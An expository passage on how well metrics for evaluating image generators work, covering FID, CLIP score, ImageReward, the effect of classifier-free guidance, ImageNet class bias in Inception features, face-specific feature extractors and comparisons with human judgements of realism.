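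The FID is best at a guidance scale of 1.1 for the small images and 1.3 for the larger ones. The Inception score is still rising at 5, the strongest guidance tested, but it rises almost automatically because guidance makes images easier to classify. The 128-pixel model has nearly the same FID without guidance as at a scale of 2, although the guided images have far clearer objects and less variety. As with versions B and D of StyleGAN, the FID alone isn't enough to tell which fault a model has.

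### Stable Diffusion on COCO captions

The conflict is sharper for text-to-image models, because researchers also score each image individually. ImageReward, a network trained on human judgements, predicts how much people will like an image made for a given prompt. The CLIP score uses a network trained on pairs of images and captions to measure how well an image matches its prompt.

*Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (Lee, Pak and colleagues, 2025), a paper on reducing the computation needed for guidance, also measured how the standard settings affect these scores. It used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used open model, with 30,000 captions from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. The captions' own photographs served as the reference set.

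| Guidance scale | Denoising steps | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) | ImageReward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 50 | 8.44 | 25.15 | −0.29 |
| 4.5 | 50 | 10.64 | 25.94 | 0.01 |
| 7.5 | 50 | 14.13 | 26.30 | 0.15 |
| 8.5 | 50 | 14.90 | 26.37 | 0.17 |
| 7.5 | 35 | 13.34 | 26.32 | 0.13 |
| 7.5 | 20 | 13.37 | 26.37 | 0.10 |

Tuning the guidance scale for the lowest FID would lead to a choice of 2.5, the setting with the worst ImageReward. Lee and colleagues inspected images generated at that scale and found poor detail or a weak match with the prompt. It was also the lowest scale they tried, so weaker guidance might have given an even lower FID.

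The same problem affects methods that speed up sampling, since researchers often accept such a method if it leaves the FID unchanged. Lee and colleagues tested one such method, Selective Guidance, which cut the number of network evaluations from 100 to 70. It improved the FID from 14.13 to 12.90, but ImageReward fell from 0.15 to −0.07.

More denoising steps reduce the numerical error in each image, but the FID is flat from 20 to 35 steps and then gets worse. Of the two sample-level scores, ImageReward rises with the number of steps, while the CLIP score falls slightly.

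The effect of the number of steps also depends on the model. *Optimize Your Sampling* (2026) reports FIDs on COCO captions for three models with their default samplers. Going from 10 to 50 steps worsened the FID of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 24.3 to 26.1 and that of DeepFloyd from 25.8 to 27.7. It improved the FID of the larger Stable Diffusion XL from 26.1 to 25.2.

### Splitting the distance by direction

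Lee and Kim call it "sign reversal" when a change improves the average sample-level score but worsens the Fréchet distance (FD). To find the cause, they split the FD into contributions from different directions in feature space.

The FD is the average squared distance that the transport map $T$ moves a point $x$ of the real Gaussian. For a direction $w$ of length 1, the directional distance counts only the part of each move that lies along $w$:

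$$\mathrm{FD}(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(w\cdot(x-T(x))\right)^2\right] .$$

Take a full set of perpendicular directions $w_1, \dots, w_D$, with $D = 2{,}048$ for Inception features. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of any move is the sum of its squared components along these directions. Averaging both sides over $x$ gives

$$\mathrm{FD} = \sum_{k=1}^{D} \mathrm{FD}(w_k) .$$

Each part has two sources. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two means, $\Sigma_1$ the real covariance and $A$ the matrix in the transport map. A point's move is then $\delta + (I-A)(x-m_1)$. The second term averages to zero, so the cross terms vanish:

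$$\mathrm{FD}(w) = (w\cdot\delta)^2 + w^{\top}(I-A)\,\Sigma_1\,(I-A)\,w .$$

The first term is the mean part, and the second is the covariance part.

In the two-dimensional example from the derivation, the FD was 1.945, including the effect of a shift of 1 along the horizontal axis. The horizontal direction contributes 1.316, of which 1 is the mean part, and the vertical direction contributes 0.628. These contributions differ from the distances computed on each axis separately, because the full map also has to correct the correlation between the two features. For example, the horizontal standard deviations are 2 and 1.58, which would give a covariance part of only 0.18 for that axis alone, instead of 0.316.

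The parts add up for any choice of perpendicular directions, so the choice matters. Lee and Kim use the eigenvectors of the matrix

$$M = \mathbb{E}\left[(x-T(x))(x-T(x))^{\top}\right] ,$$

for which $\mathrm{FD}(w) = w^{\top}Mw$. The first eigenvector is the direction with the largest possible share of the distance, the second has the largest share among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on.

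### A shift towards simple pictures

Lee and Kim measured an FID of 14.6 on COCO with 50 sampling steps and a guidance scale of 7.5. The first direction accounts for 24.0% of this FID, the second for 3.8% and the third for 2.5%. An even split would give each direction about 0.05%.

Directions in Inception's feature space have no labels, so Lee and Kim built a dictionary of 24 photographic concepts. Each concept is a pair of opposite descriptions, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene. They used CLIP to find the 10% of COCO photographs closest to each description, and took the difference between the two groups' average Inception features as the concept's direction. They then approximated the first eigenvector with a weighted sum of as few concept directions as possible. Simplicity of composition had a weight of 0.55, and no other concept exceeded 0.12. The sum had a cosine similarity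 of 0.74 with the eigenvector.

The name is therefore a fair but incomplete description. The simplicity direction alone accounts for 10.9% of the FID, less than half of the eigenvector's share.

Along the first eigenvector, the generated images lie towards the simple, single-subject end, and their average is 0.69 standard deviations from that of the photographs. The difference in means accounts for 85% of this direction's contribution to the FID, or about 3.0 of the total 14.6 points. Because the eigenvector is almost parallel to the difference between the two means, this is nearly all of the FID's mean term. The mean term is therefore about a fifth of the total, and the rest comes from differences in covariance spread over many directions.

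The second direction mixes brightness, weather and whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. Along it, the averages of the generated images and the photographs match, but the generated images have 0.56 times the variance of the photographs. Along the third direction, which concerns food, they have 1.16 times the variance.

To explain the effect of more steps, Lee and Kim generated eight sets of images, with 15 to 50 steps, and measured them along the same directions. For each direction, they fitted a straight line to its contribution as a function of the total FID. The slopes add up to 1, so each slope is that direction's share of the change. The first direction, which tracks simple composition, has a slope of 0.66, or about two thirds of the rise in FID. The second and third have slopes of 0.03 and 0.02. As the number of steps grew, the average of the generated images moved from 0.58 to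 0.69 standard deviations away from the photographs.

The first direction accounts for two thirds of the net change, but only about 40% of the rise before later directions offset part of it. The running total of the slopes, starting from the first direction, climbs to 1.62 at around the 440th direction and then falls back to 1. The contributions of the remaining directions shrink as the number of sampling steps increases, because the generated features vary about 1.5% less in those directions.

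Lee and Kim repeated the 50-step analysis with DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, and found a similar main direction. It again pointed towards simple compositions and accounted for 14.0% of the distance. The generated average was 2.2 standard deviations from the real one, a much clearer separation than with Inception, but the match with named concepts was weaker, with a cosine similarity of 0.41.

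### The same steps, six reference sets

Lee and Pak had run the step experiment against six reference sets, and Lee and Kim applied their decomposition to the same six. FFHQ and CelebA-HQ contain faces, MJHQ-30K contains images generated with Midjourney, and Flickr30K, like COCO, contains captioned photographs. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in FID that a straight-line fit to precision or recall explains.

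| Reference set | FID as steps increase | $R^2$ with precision | $R^2$ with recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ | improves | 0.989 | 0.672 |
| CelebA-HQ | improves | 0.951 | 0.001 |
| MJHQ-30K | nearly flat | 0.734 | 0.025 |
| ImageNet | worsens | 0.690 | 0.949 |
| Flickr30K | worsens | 0.314 | 0.850 |
| COCO | worsens | 0.676 | 0.833 |

Lee and Pak attribute the difference to how concentrated each reference set is in feature space. They found the same dependence on the reference set when they replaced Inception with DINOv2, and when they replaced the Fréchet distance with the KID. But their two measures of concentration mainly separate the faces from the other reference sets. MJHQ-30K and Flickr30K have similar densities and the same effective rank (a measure of how many directions the features spread over), yet the FID is flat on one and worsens on the other. Their simplified mathematical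 model explains why the FID responds more strongly on some sets than on others, but not why the response changes sign.

The directional analysis explains this more directly. Adding steps moved the average of the generated features in a similar direction in all six comparisons, with cosine similarities between 0.52 and 0.88. On COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, the average moved away from the reference set along the first eigenvector and the FID rose, but on the two face sets it moved closer and the FID fell. The average also moved away on MJHQ-30K, but the contributions of the later directions shrank, which cancelled the effect.

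### Lost variety or a shifted mean?

The FID might worsen in these experiments because the generator loses variety, if the metric has a recall bias. The high $R^2$ values for recall on COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet are only weak evidence for this, because each comes from just eight settings along a single sweep. Any two quantities that change smoothly with the number of steps will be correlated, whether or not one affects the other.

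The decomposition suggests that recall bias explains little of the rise in FID, most of which comes from the shift in the mean. The FID does penalise the narrow range of lighting and settings along the second direction, but that direction contributes just 3% of the rise. In the later directions, a slightly narrower spread improved the score, which is the opposite of what a recall bias would produce.

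However, a shift in the mean doesn't rule out lost variety. A generator that never produced cluttered scenes would also have a mean closer to the simple end, just as dropping one of two modes moved the mean in the earlier one-feature example. Lee and Kim compared each photograph with the image generated from its caption and found the generated images slightly further towards the simple end. That looks more like a small shift across many captions than a missing group of scenes, but the mean alone can't distinguish between the two.

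Lost variety remains a strong candidate explanation for the effect of guidance, because Lee and Kim decomposed only the effect of steps. Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance as Variance Matching*, tested many guidance scales on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a later model, and found the best recall at a scale of 1, which means no guidance. They suggest that guidance pushes neighbouring samples towards the same result because the error it amplifies is similar for similar noisy images. In a two-dimensional test with ten clusters, stronger guidance concentrated the samples in fewer clusters while keeping them on real ones.

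### Mismatch with the reference set

The FID can also worsen without any loss of variety if the generator's style moves away from the reference photographs. COCO contains many cluttered everyday scenes, so a model that draws a tidy picture of a caption's main subject may satisfy the user and still differ systematically from COCO. The results on faces fit this explanation, since a similar change in the generated images improved the FID there.

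The six comparisons don't completely isolate the effect of the reference set, because each set came with its own prompts and so the generated images changed too. Lee and Pak acknowledge that Stable Diffusion 1.5 may also be better at some subjects than others.

Ho and Salimans varied the number of steps for a model trained on ImageNet itself. At a guidance scale of 1.3, going from 128 to 256 steps improved the FID from 3.04 to 2.43, and 1,024 steps gave 2.43 again. At a scale of 5, the FID stayed between 21.45 and 21.55 throughout. The worsening that Lee and Pak saw on ImageNet therefore doesn't always occur with that reference set. It probably depends on how much ImageNet's images differ from those Stable Diffusion produces when given a class name, although the two experiments also used very different numbers of steps.

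### What the sample-level scores reward

The conflict between the FID and ImageReward could come from ImageReward as easily as from the FID. ImageReward scores one image at a time, so a loss of variety across the set cannot lower it. It also does not measure realism. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) reports an average ImageReward of 0.38 for real COCO photographs, whereas images that Lee and colleagues generated from COCO captions with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large averaged 1.04. The two averages come from different samples of 1,000 captions, but the gap is large. A generator can therefore score well above real photographs, and raising its score further may make its images less like real photographs.

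Strong colour may be part of what raises an ImageReward score. *Guidance Matters* (2026) compared images made at different guidance scales and found that ImageReward rose significantly with colour saturation for 14 of 20 prompts in one test and 12 of 20 in another. Guidance changes more than colour, so the correlation doesn't prove that saturation itself raises the score. *CACFG* (2026) notes that HPSv2, another network trained on human preferences, and the CLIP score can also keep improving at strong guidance while the images get worse and more saturated.

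Human judgements help to distinguish a fault in these scores from a real loss of image quality. Backour and colleagues ran an informal blind study in which 41 people cast 1,458 votes on pairs of images generated from the same caption and initial noise but with different guidance settings. One setting, 4.14, came from the paper's own rule. A diffusion model's predictions of the clean image vary less than real images do, and the rule picks the scale at which guidance restores the missing variance.

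| Guidance scale | Reason for choosing it | FID | FD on DINOv2 features | CLIP score | Rating from votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Lowest FID | 13.40 | 251.4 | 26.1 | 874 |
| 2.4 | Lowest FD on DINOv2 features | 15.60 | 227.1 | 26.8 | 985 |
| 4.14 | Matching variance | 20.15 | 240.0 | 27.1 | 1048 |
| 4.5 | Published default | 20.58 | 242.4 | 27.2 | – |
| 11.5 | Highest CLIP score | 23.26 | 280.5 | 27.4 | – |

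The ratings work like those in chess, so the 174-point gap between 4.14 and 1.6 means that people would prefer the more strongly guided image in about 73% of decided comparisons. Each rating is uncertain by around 40 points, so the FID-tuned setting is clearly rated low, but the difference between 2.4 and 4.14 is less certain.

People also judged individual images at the FID-tuned scale to be worse, so the conflict isn't just an artifact of ImageReward. But the voters saw only two images at a time, so they couldn't notice a loss of variety. Their votes show that tuning for the FID can harm individual samples, but not that 4.14 is the better setting for someone who needs a varied set.

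A setting can also have both a good FD and a high rating. Backour and colleagues used their rule to choose a separate guidance scale for each noise level. The resulting schedule had the highest rating in the study, 1088, and an FD of 224.0 on DINOv2 features, slightly better than that of the best constant scale. Its FID was 20.13, about 50% higher than that of the setting people liked least.

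## What an ImageNet classifier measures in images of faces

Photographs of faces are among the most common test data for image generators, but the Inception-v3 network behind the FID was trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which include bow ties, seat belts and oboes but not faces. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) found that the FID of face images depends heavily on objects around the face, and that it can fall by two thirds without any clear improvement in the images.

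### One linear step from the class scores

Inception-v3 turns its 2,048 features $f$ into one score per class with a single linear step:

$$\ell = Wf + b ,$$

where the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are fixed after training. A standard formula, the softmax, then converts the scores into probabilities. The features exist only to produce these scores, so training gave the network no reason to keep information that doesn't help to separate the classes.

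The linear step also converts the feature statistics in the FID into statistics of the class scores. If the features have mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the scores have mean $Wm + b$ and covariance $W\Sigma W^{\top}$. Two sets of images with an FID of zero therefore have the same average score for "seat belt" and the same covariance between the scores for "seat belt" and "sunglasses".

The classifier has about twice as many features as classes, so its features can change in more than 1,000 independent directions without affecting any class score. In principle, the FID could depend mainly on those directions. To check, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also computed the Fréchet distance on the class scores for many snapshots of StyleGAN2 taken during training, and found that it correlated almost perfectly with the FID. They caution that this may not hold for other generators.

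This result changes how to interpret an earlier finding by Lucic and colleagues, who got similar rankings from Inception and VGG. VGG is an ImageNet classifier too, so the agreement between the two networks is little evidence that networks trained for other tasks would give similar rankings. FID also depends on which copy of Inception is used. The same StyleGAN2 had an FID of 5.30 with the weights distributed for TensorFlow and 3.69 with PyTorch's.

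### Which parts of a face photograph affect the FID

The FID describes a set of images, so it has no value for a single picture. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues worked around this by measuring the influence of one added image:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the features for 50,000 real photographs and 49,999 generated faces.
2. Add one more generated face and compute the FID of the completed set.
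3. Go back to the layer before pooling, where Inception represents the face as 2,048 maps of 8 × 8 values. Each feature is the average of one map. Calculate how strongly the FID responds to a small change in each map, and square the result to get a weight.
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps up, and enlarge the sum to the size of the picture.

Each feature is an unweighted average over 64 positions, so a given change affects the FID equally at any of them. The heatmap therefore shows where in the image the most influential features are active.

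For faces from StyleGAN2, these places were usually outside the face. They coincided with the object in Inception's top class prediction, such as a seat belt or a bow tie, although the calculation did not use the class predictions. The average heatmap over 50,000 generated images also peaked away from the face. On pictures of cats, which do have ImageNet classes, the heatmaps were more often centred on the animal but still highlighted background objects such as washbasins.

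A heatmap can mislead, so Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also split each image's pixels into an important half and an unimportant half and added noise to one half at a time. Noise in the important half raised the FID more.

Other networks respond to different areas. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents similar heatmaps for 12 extractors. The heatmaps for convolutional networks, which include Inception, mainly highlighted compact objects such as microphones, hats and sunglasses. Those for transformers, a newer design that relates distant parts of an image directly, covered wider areas.

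### Choosing images by their class

If the FID mostly compares class predictions, matching the predictions alone should lower it. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested this without changing the generator. They recorded the classifier's top class for each of 50,000 real photographs, then generated faces until they had as many in each class as the real set. If 3,000 real photographs had "bow tie" as their top class, for example, they would keep only the first 3,000 generated images with that prediction. Filling every class took between 800,000 and 1.5 million generated images, depending on the dataset. The FID on faces fell by 11%, from 5.30 to 4.70.

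A second experiment matched all the features at once:

1. Generate 250,000 candidate images and compute their Inception features $f_i$.
2. Give each image a positive weight $w_i$, and compute the mean and covariance of the generated set with these weights. The mean, for instance, becomes $\sum_i w_i f_i / \sum_i w_i$.
3. Adjust the weights by gradient descent until the FID stops falling.
4. Draw 50,000 images from the candidates, with probabilities proportional to the weights. An image can appear more than once.

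The FID on faces fell to 1.78. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then scored the same selections with other extractors: ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier; SwAV, which learned from ImageNet photographs without their labels; and CLIP, which learned from captioned images.

| Features used for the Fréchet distance | Random faces | Top class matched | All features matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (FID) | 5.30 | 4.70 | 1.78 |
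| ResNet-50 | 6.11 | 5.59 | 3.85 |
| SwAV | 1.42 | 1.41 | 1.24 |
| CLIP | 2.76 | 2.74 | 2.64 |

The second selection lowered the FID by 66% but the Fréchet distance on CLIP features by only 4%. The Kernel Inception distance, which applies a different formula to the same features as the FID, fell by 88%, so changing the formula without changing the features does not prevent such drops.

The images looked much the same as before. Realistic faces and faces with obvious faults were about equally common among the 10% of faces with the lowest weights and the 10% with the highest. The researchers inspected the images themselves and did not use independent judges, but a two-thirds cut in FID would normally be a major advance and easy to see.

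Fitting to chance features of one reference sample, as happened with Chen's noise images, can explain only a small part of the drop in FID from the selection. The same generator had an FID of 8.31 with 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images, and 5.30 with 50,000 of each. Extending the line in $1/N$ gives a sampling error of about 0.75 points at 50,000 images, while the selection lowered FID by 3.52.

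The selection barely improved the Fréchet distance computed with CLIP features, which weakens a stronger objection, that it made the generated set a more faithful copy of the data. If too few generated people wear bow ties, adding more does make the set more faithful, even though no single face looks better. But CLIP's features should also reflect that change, so the distance computed with them should have improved more.

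A few classes account for most of the effect. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues repeated the weighting using each image's $N$ most probable classes without their probabilities. Matching ten classes per image lowered the FID a great deal, and larger lists brought it close to the 1.78 of the full method. Classes from the middle of the ranking had much less influence.

Full matching also lowered the FID by 63% for cats and 42% for dogs, so the weakness extends to datasets whose subjects, unlike faces, have ImageNet classes.

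Yang and colleagues repeated the simpler test on faces and found a smaller drop, from 2.81 to 2.65. The distances computed with ConvNeXt and RepVGG, which are also ImageNet classifiers, didn't improve when the selection matched Inception's predictions. Training on ImageNet's classes evidently doesn't make every network respond to the selection as ResNet-50 did.

### A generator that benefits from ImageNet pretraining

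A training method could accidentally have an effect similar to selecting images this way. The discriminator in a Projected GAN receives features from a network already trained on ImageNet, which makes training much faster. Those features may also push the generator to reproduce the details that Inception responds to.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues trained Projected FastGAN, a generator of this kind, on the FFHQ face photographs and compared it with StyleGAN2 when the two had nearly equal FIDs.

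| Generator | FID | Recall | Fréchet distance on CLIP features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected FastGAN | 5.28 | 0.45 | 4.67 |
| StyleGAN2 | 5.30 | 0.46 | 2.76 |

Projected FastGAN's faces had visibly more distortions. Recall was almost the same, so a difference in variety is unlikely to have compensated for them. CLIP's features clearly separate the two generators and rank the one with fewer distortions higher. This also answers the doubt that CLIP's features might be too insensitive to register any improvement in the selection experiment.

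In two studies, people preferred faces generated by StyleGAN2 models to those generated by Projected GAN. *Projected GANs Converge Faster* (2021), which introduced Projected GAN, reports that StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 for small datasets, got 32% of the votes for fidelity on FFHQ and Projected GAN got 5%. Most of the remaining votes went to real photographs. Yang and colleagues found a much narrower preference for StyleGAN2 over Projected GAN, 55% to 45%, although StyleGAN2's published FID was worse (3.66 against 3.39).

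Pretrained networks can still improve a GAN's images. Over all ten datasets in the Projected GAN study, Projected GAN won 25% of fidelity votes and StyleGAN2-ADA won 15%. *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training* (2021) also used pretrained networks in the discriminator. Its method had a better FID than StyleGAN2-ADA, and people preferred it too, choosing it in 63.5% of comparisons for cats, 60.5% for churches and 53.8% for faces, where its advantage was smallest.

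The accidental distortion is therefore a problem when comparing different generators. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues consider the FID dependable for following a single training run and for tuning a model's settings, partly based on reports from people who had trained more than 10,000 generative models. They distrust it for comparing generators that differ in architecture or training method, particularly if only one has used ImageNet, and recommend checking any gain with an extractor not trained on ImageNet.

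### Changing one attribute at a time

Heatmaps show where the FID is sensitive, but not how much a particular attribute affects it. Kabra and Balakrishnan (2023), in *F?D*, measured this effect by editing 1,427 generated faces with light skin and short hair, and without hats, glasses or make-up. Each edit changed one attribute, such as adding a hat or darkening the skin, and so produced a pair of faces. They assembled two sets of 1,000 faces from these pairs that differed mainly in how many had the attribute, and recorded how the Fréchet distance grew as that difference increased.

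With Inception features, hats had the largest effect on the Fréchet distance, while wrinkles, fuller faces and frowns had very little. Features from SwAV, which was trained on ImageNet without its labels, gave a similar result. This suggests that the photographs in the training set matter as well as the classes.

The edits varied in size. For hats, Kabra and Balakrishnan used Stable Diffusion to repaint everything from the lower forehead to the top of the picture, while most other edits were subtler adjustments within StyleGAN2. Some of the effect of hats may therefore come from the size of the change and the use of a second generator. The edits also had side effects, such as more wrinkled skin when glasses were added. Comparisons between extractors are safer because every extractor received the same images. Some extractors gave more weight to skin tone than Inception did.

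In a second experiment, Kabra and Balakrishnan took real photographs and blurred one part of every face so heavily that no detail remained. Blurring the eyes hardly changed the distance computed from Inception or SwAV features. A generator that always blurred the eyes could therefore have almost the same FID as one that drew them properly, while producing too few hats would raise its FID.

Three of the six extractors were trained only on faces, and they had their own weaknesses. FairFace, a classifier of race, age and gender, was very sensitive to hair length, probably because hair length helps to predict gender. FairFace and a version of SwAV trained on FFHQ both responded weakly to blurred eyes, noses or mouths. A face-recognition network responded more strongly to this blurring and was less sensitive to hair, which can change without changing a person's identity. CLIP responded to every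 attribute and every blurred region.

The choice can change the ranking of generators. In the table, lower is better and only values in the same column are comparable.

| Generator | Inception (FID) | FairFace | SwAV trained on faces | Face recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 17.8 |
| Latent diffusion model | 10.0 | 10.9 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| EG3D, a GAN that models faces in 3D | 16.5 | 34.2 | 9.2 | 162.0 |
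| NVAE, a variational autoencoder | 35.9 | 56.9 | 5.8 | 44.1 |

StyleGAN2 ranks first with every extractor except the face-recognition network, with which the diffusion model ranks first. In that network's feature space, StyleGAN2 has higher precision than the diffusion model (59.4% against 37.8%) but lower recall, at only 3.5%. Kabra and Balakrishnan suspect that StyleGAN2 produces too narrow a range of identities.

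### An extractor trained on faces

In *Facial Image Feature Analysis and its Specialization for Fréchet Distance and Neighborhoods*, Cetin, Schesch and colleagues (2024) built a feature extractor for faces to compute Fréchet distances. They collected 30,000 face photographs that were in no public dataset, so that no generator could have trained on them. They then trained a network on these photographs with DINO, a method that needs no labels. The network has 2,048 features, like Inception.

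They then compared 19 sets of images with CelebA-HQ, a set of high-quality celebrity portraits. Turning the portraits upside down changed the FID less than replacing them with the faces in FFHQ did. Erasing small random patches raised it above the FID of a set of car photographs. The face extractor gave a large distance for upside-down faces and for cars, and a small one for erased patches.

Inception's features contain information about faces. When Cetin and colleagues trained a small network on them to predict gender, it classified 96.4% of CelebA-HQ faces correctly and 84.9% of faces from a separate collection. With the face extractor's features, the figures were 92.6% and 85.9%. The FID can still give this information little weight. A classifier can amplify a small but reliable difference, whereas the Fréchet distance squares each difference without rescaling it. If one attribute shifts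 the average features a tenth as far as another, it adds a hundredth as much to the mean term.

Cetin and colleagues also ran three user studies, with 26 participants and 3,432 answers in total. In one, participants saw a reference picture and its nearest neighbours in each feature space, and chose the more similar group. For portraits with accessories, the face extractor got 58% of the votes when participants judged the similarity of the person, but Inception got 59% when they judged the whole image. For randomly chosen portraits, Inception got 72% of the votes on overall similarity. Inception tended to match people with similar hats or microphones, while an object in front of the face could make the face extractor's matches worse.

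Raters in another study scored how realistic the images looked from 1 to 5. Cetin and colleagues rescaled the distances from CelebA-HQ to make the two extractors comparable.

| Images | Realism rating | FID, rescaled | Distance with face extractor, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real FFHQ photographs | 4.12 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| StyleGAN2, truncated | 4.03 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| StyleGAN2, not truncated | 3.19 | 1.09 | 0.94 |
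| PGGAN, an older GAN | 1.93 | 0.83 | 0.09 |

PGGAN got the best score with both extractors, though people found its images by far the least realistic. It had trained on CelebA-HQ, the reference set, while the StyleGAN2 models had trained on FFHQ, which gave PGGAN an advantage in matching the content. The face extractor made that advantage much larger. Its score was more sensitive than Inception's to the resemblance between PGGAN's faces and the CelebA-HQ population, and less sensitive to the faults that people saw in them.

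## Rankings under other image feature extractors

The face extractor of Cetin and colleagues gave PGGAN an even better score than Inception did, although people found PGGAN's images the least realistic. The opposite approach is to use a network trained on a much wider range of images than ImageNet's. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* by comparing nine extractors on images from 41 generative models and paying more than 1,000 people to judge the same models.

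### A human ranking of 41 models

Thirteen of the models were trained on CIFAR-10, eleven on ImageNet, nine on FFHQ faces and eight on LSUN bedrooms. Most were GANs or diffusion models. Stein and colleagues ran each model at the settings that gave its lowest FID, with one deliberate exception.

Each participant judged a single model:

1. The participant practised on 40 images, calling each one real or fake and then seeing the correct answer.
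2. The test followed the same format with 200 new images in random order, half of them from the training set and half from the model. There was no time limit.
3. The share of wrong answers was the participant's error rate. A rate of 50% would mean that people could only guess.

At least 25 people judged each model, and together they gave about 207,000 answers. The table shows some of the results, with FIDs that Stein and colleagues recalculated.

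| Model | Training data | Human error rate (higher is better) | FID | FD on DINOv2 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2, diffusion | ImageNet | 28.6% | 2.80 | 79 |
| StyleGAN-XL, GAN | ImageNet | 15.3% | 2.91 | 215 |
| ADM, diffusion | ImageNet | 26.6% | 11.84 | 203 |
| BigGAN, GAN | ImageNet | 15.8% | 7.94 | 401 |
| ADM with dropout, diffusion | Bedrooms | 38.7% | 2.20 | 60 |
| DDPM, diffusion | Bedrooms | 26.7% | 5.18 | 230 |
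| Projected GAN | Bedrooms | 14.2% | 2.23 | 636 |

DiT-XL/2 and StyleGAN-XL have almost the same FID, but people made nearly twice as many mistakes when telling DiT-XL/2's images from photographs. ADM's FID on ImageNet is far worse than either GAN's, yet its images were much harder to tell from photographs. People's error rates were significantly higher for diffusion models than for every other type of model on three of the four datasets, and about the same as for GANs on faces. Stein and colleagues therefore call the FID unfair to diffusion models.

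Part of this pattern may come from FID overrating certain GANs rather than underrating diffusion models. Projected GAN and StyleGAN-XL both train against networks pretrained on ImageNet, which can improve the FID without improving the images. The original StyleGAN doesn't use such networks, and on bedrooms the mismatch is smaller but still present. StyleGAN has a better FID than DDPM (2.65 against 5.18), but its error rate is lower (21.7% against 26.7%).

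The published scores can also be compared with human error rates across all 41 models. In the next table, a rank correlation of 1 means the score orders the models exactly as the human error rates do, and 0 means no relation.

| Dataset | Number of models | Rank correlation, FID | Rank correlation, FD on DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet | 11 | −0.15 | 0.84 |
| LSUN bedrooms | 8 | −0.17 | 0.98 |
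| FFHQ faces | 9 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

Using DINOv2 features brings the Fréchet distance's rankings much closer to people's on ImageNet and bedrooms, but no closer on faces. For example, people ranked InsGen and StyleGAN2-ADA second and third on the face dataset FFHQ, but the two models came sixth and eighth on DINOv2 features. The face result is uncertain because it covers nine models, but it doesn't support the general claim that DINOv2 resolves the metric's disagreement with people.

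### Variety and rare images

Human error rates measure only how real single images look, while the FD also depends on variety. The FID could therefore be right to mark down a realistic model with little variety. To check, Stein and colleagues used the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different images a set contains. It starts from a matrix of similarities between all pairs of images, divides it by the number of images, and combines the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result:

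$$\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right) .$$

If all the images have identical features, the score is 1. If $n$ images have nothing in common, it is $n$.

GigaGAN, a GAN, matched the variety of real photographs within single ImageNet classes less closely than most of the diffusion models did, but it still had a better FID than most of them. So a lack of variety in diffusion models doesn't explain the FID ranking.

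A second version of DiT-XL/2, with the guidance scale raised from 1.5 to 4, was the deliberate exception among the settings. People found its images the most realistic of all the ImageNet models, with an error rate of 33.0%. Its average Vendi score per class, on DINOv2 features, fell from 14.2 to 5.6, compared with 15.9 for real photographs. The FID rose about sixfold, from 2.80 to 17.24, while the FD on DINOv2 features rose by a quarter, from 79 to 99. Changing the extractor therefore also changed how heavily the distance penalized a loss of variety. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the DINOv2 version puts more weight on quality than on variety. For someone who needs varied images, the FID may be the more useful measure of the guided version.

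Stein and colleagues also tested whether participants mistook unusual photographs for fakes, which would have put models that generate varied images at a disadvantage. On ImageNet and FFHQ, they found no correlation between how rare a real image was and how often participants called it fake. The small correlations on the other two datasets came mostly from odd training images, such as computer-rendered bedrooms.

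### The choice of DINOv2

The nine extractors differ mainly in their training task. Inception-v3 and ConvNeXt learned to predict class labels. SwAV, SimCLRv2 and DINOv2 learned, without labels, to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. MAE learned to predict the pixels in hidden parts of an image, and data2vec learned to predict the features of those parts. CLIP learned to match images with captions. DreamSim combines two versions of CLIP with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, all three fine-tuned on human judgements of similarity.

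With Inception features, none of the common metrics correlated strongly with human judgments on datasets other than CIFAR-10. ConvNeXt, SwAV and SimCLRv2 features also did poorly, so neither a newer classifier nor training without labels is enough to fix the problem. The FD agreed with human judgments much better on features from MAE, DINOv2 and a large version of CLIP. DreamSim also did well, except on ImageNet. A smaller CLIP network, which an earlier study had proposed for this purpose, was clearly worse than the large one.

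Stein and colleagues chose DINOv2 from the successful group partly by comparing heatmaps like those of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues. CLIP's heatmaps concentrated on a few main objects, such as a bed or the eyes and lips, while MAE's spread over textures and shapes with less focus on the subject. DINOv2's usually covered the whole structure of the image and still highlighted the important objects. Preferring DINOv2 for this reason is a judgement about what an extractor should respond to, which the heatmaps alone can't confirm.

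FD also needed fewer samples with DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images: 20,000 images gave the same relative error as 50,000 did with Inception. The recommended version of DINOv2 extracted features from 50,000 images in about 15 minutes on one graphics card. The largest version took 85 minutes and gave almost the same ranking of the models.

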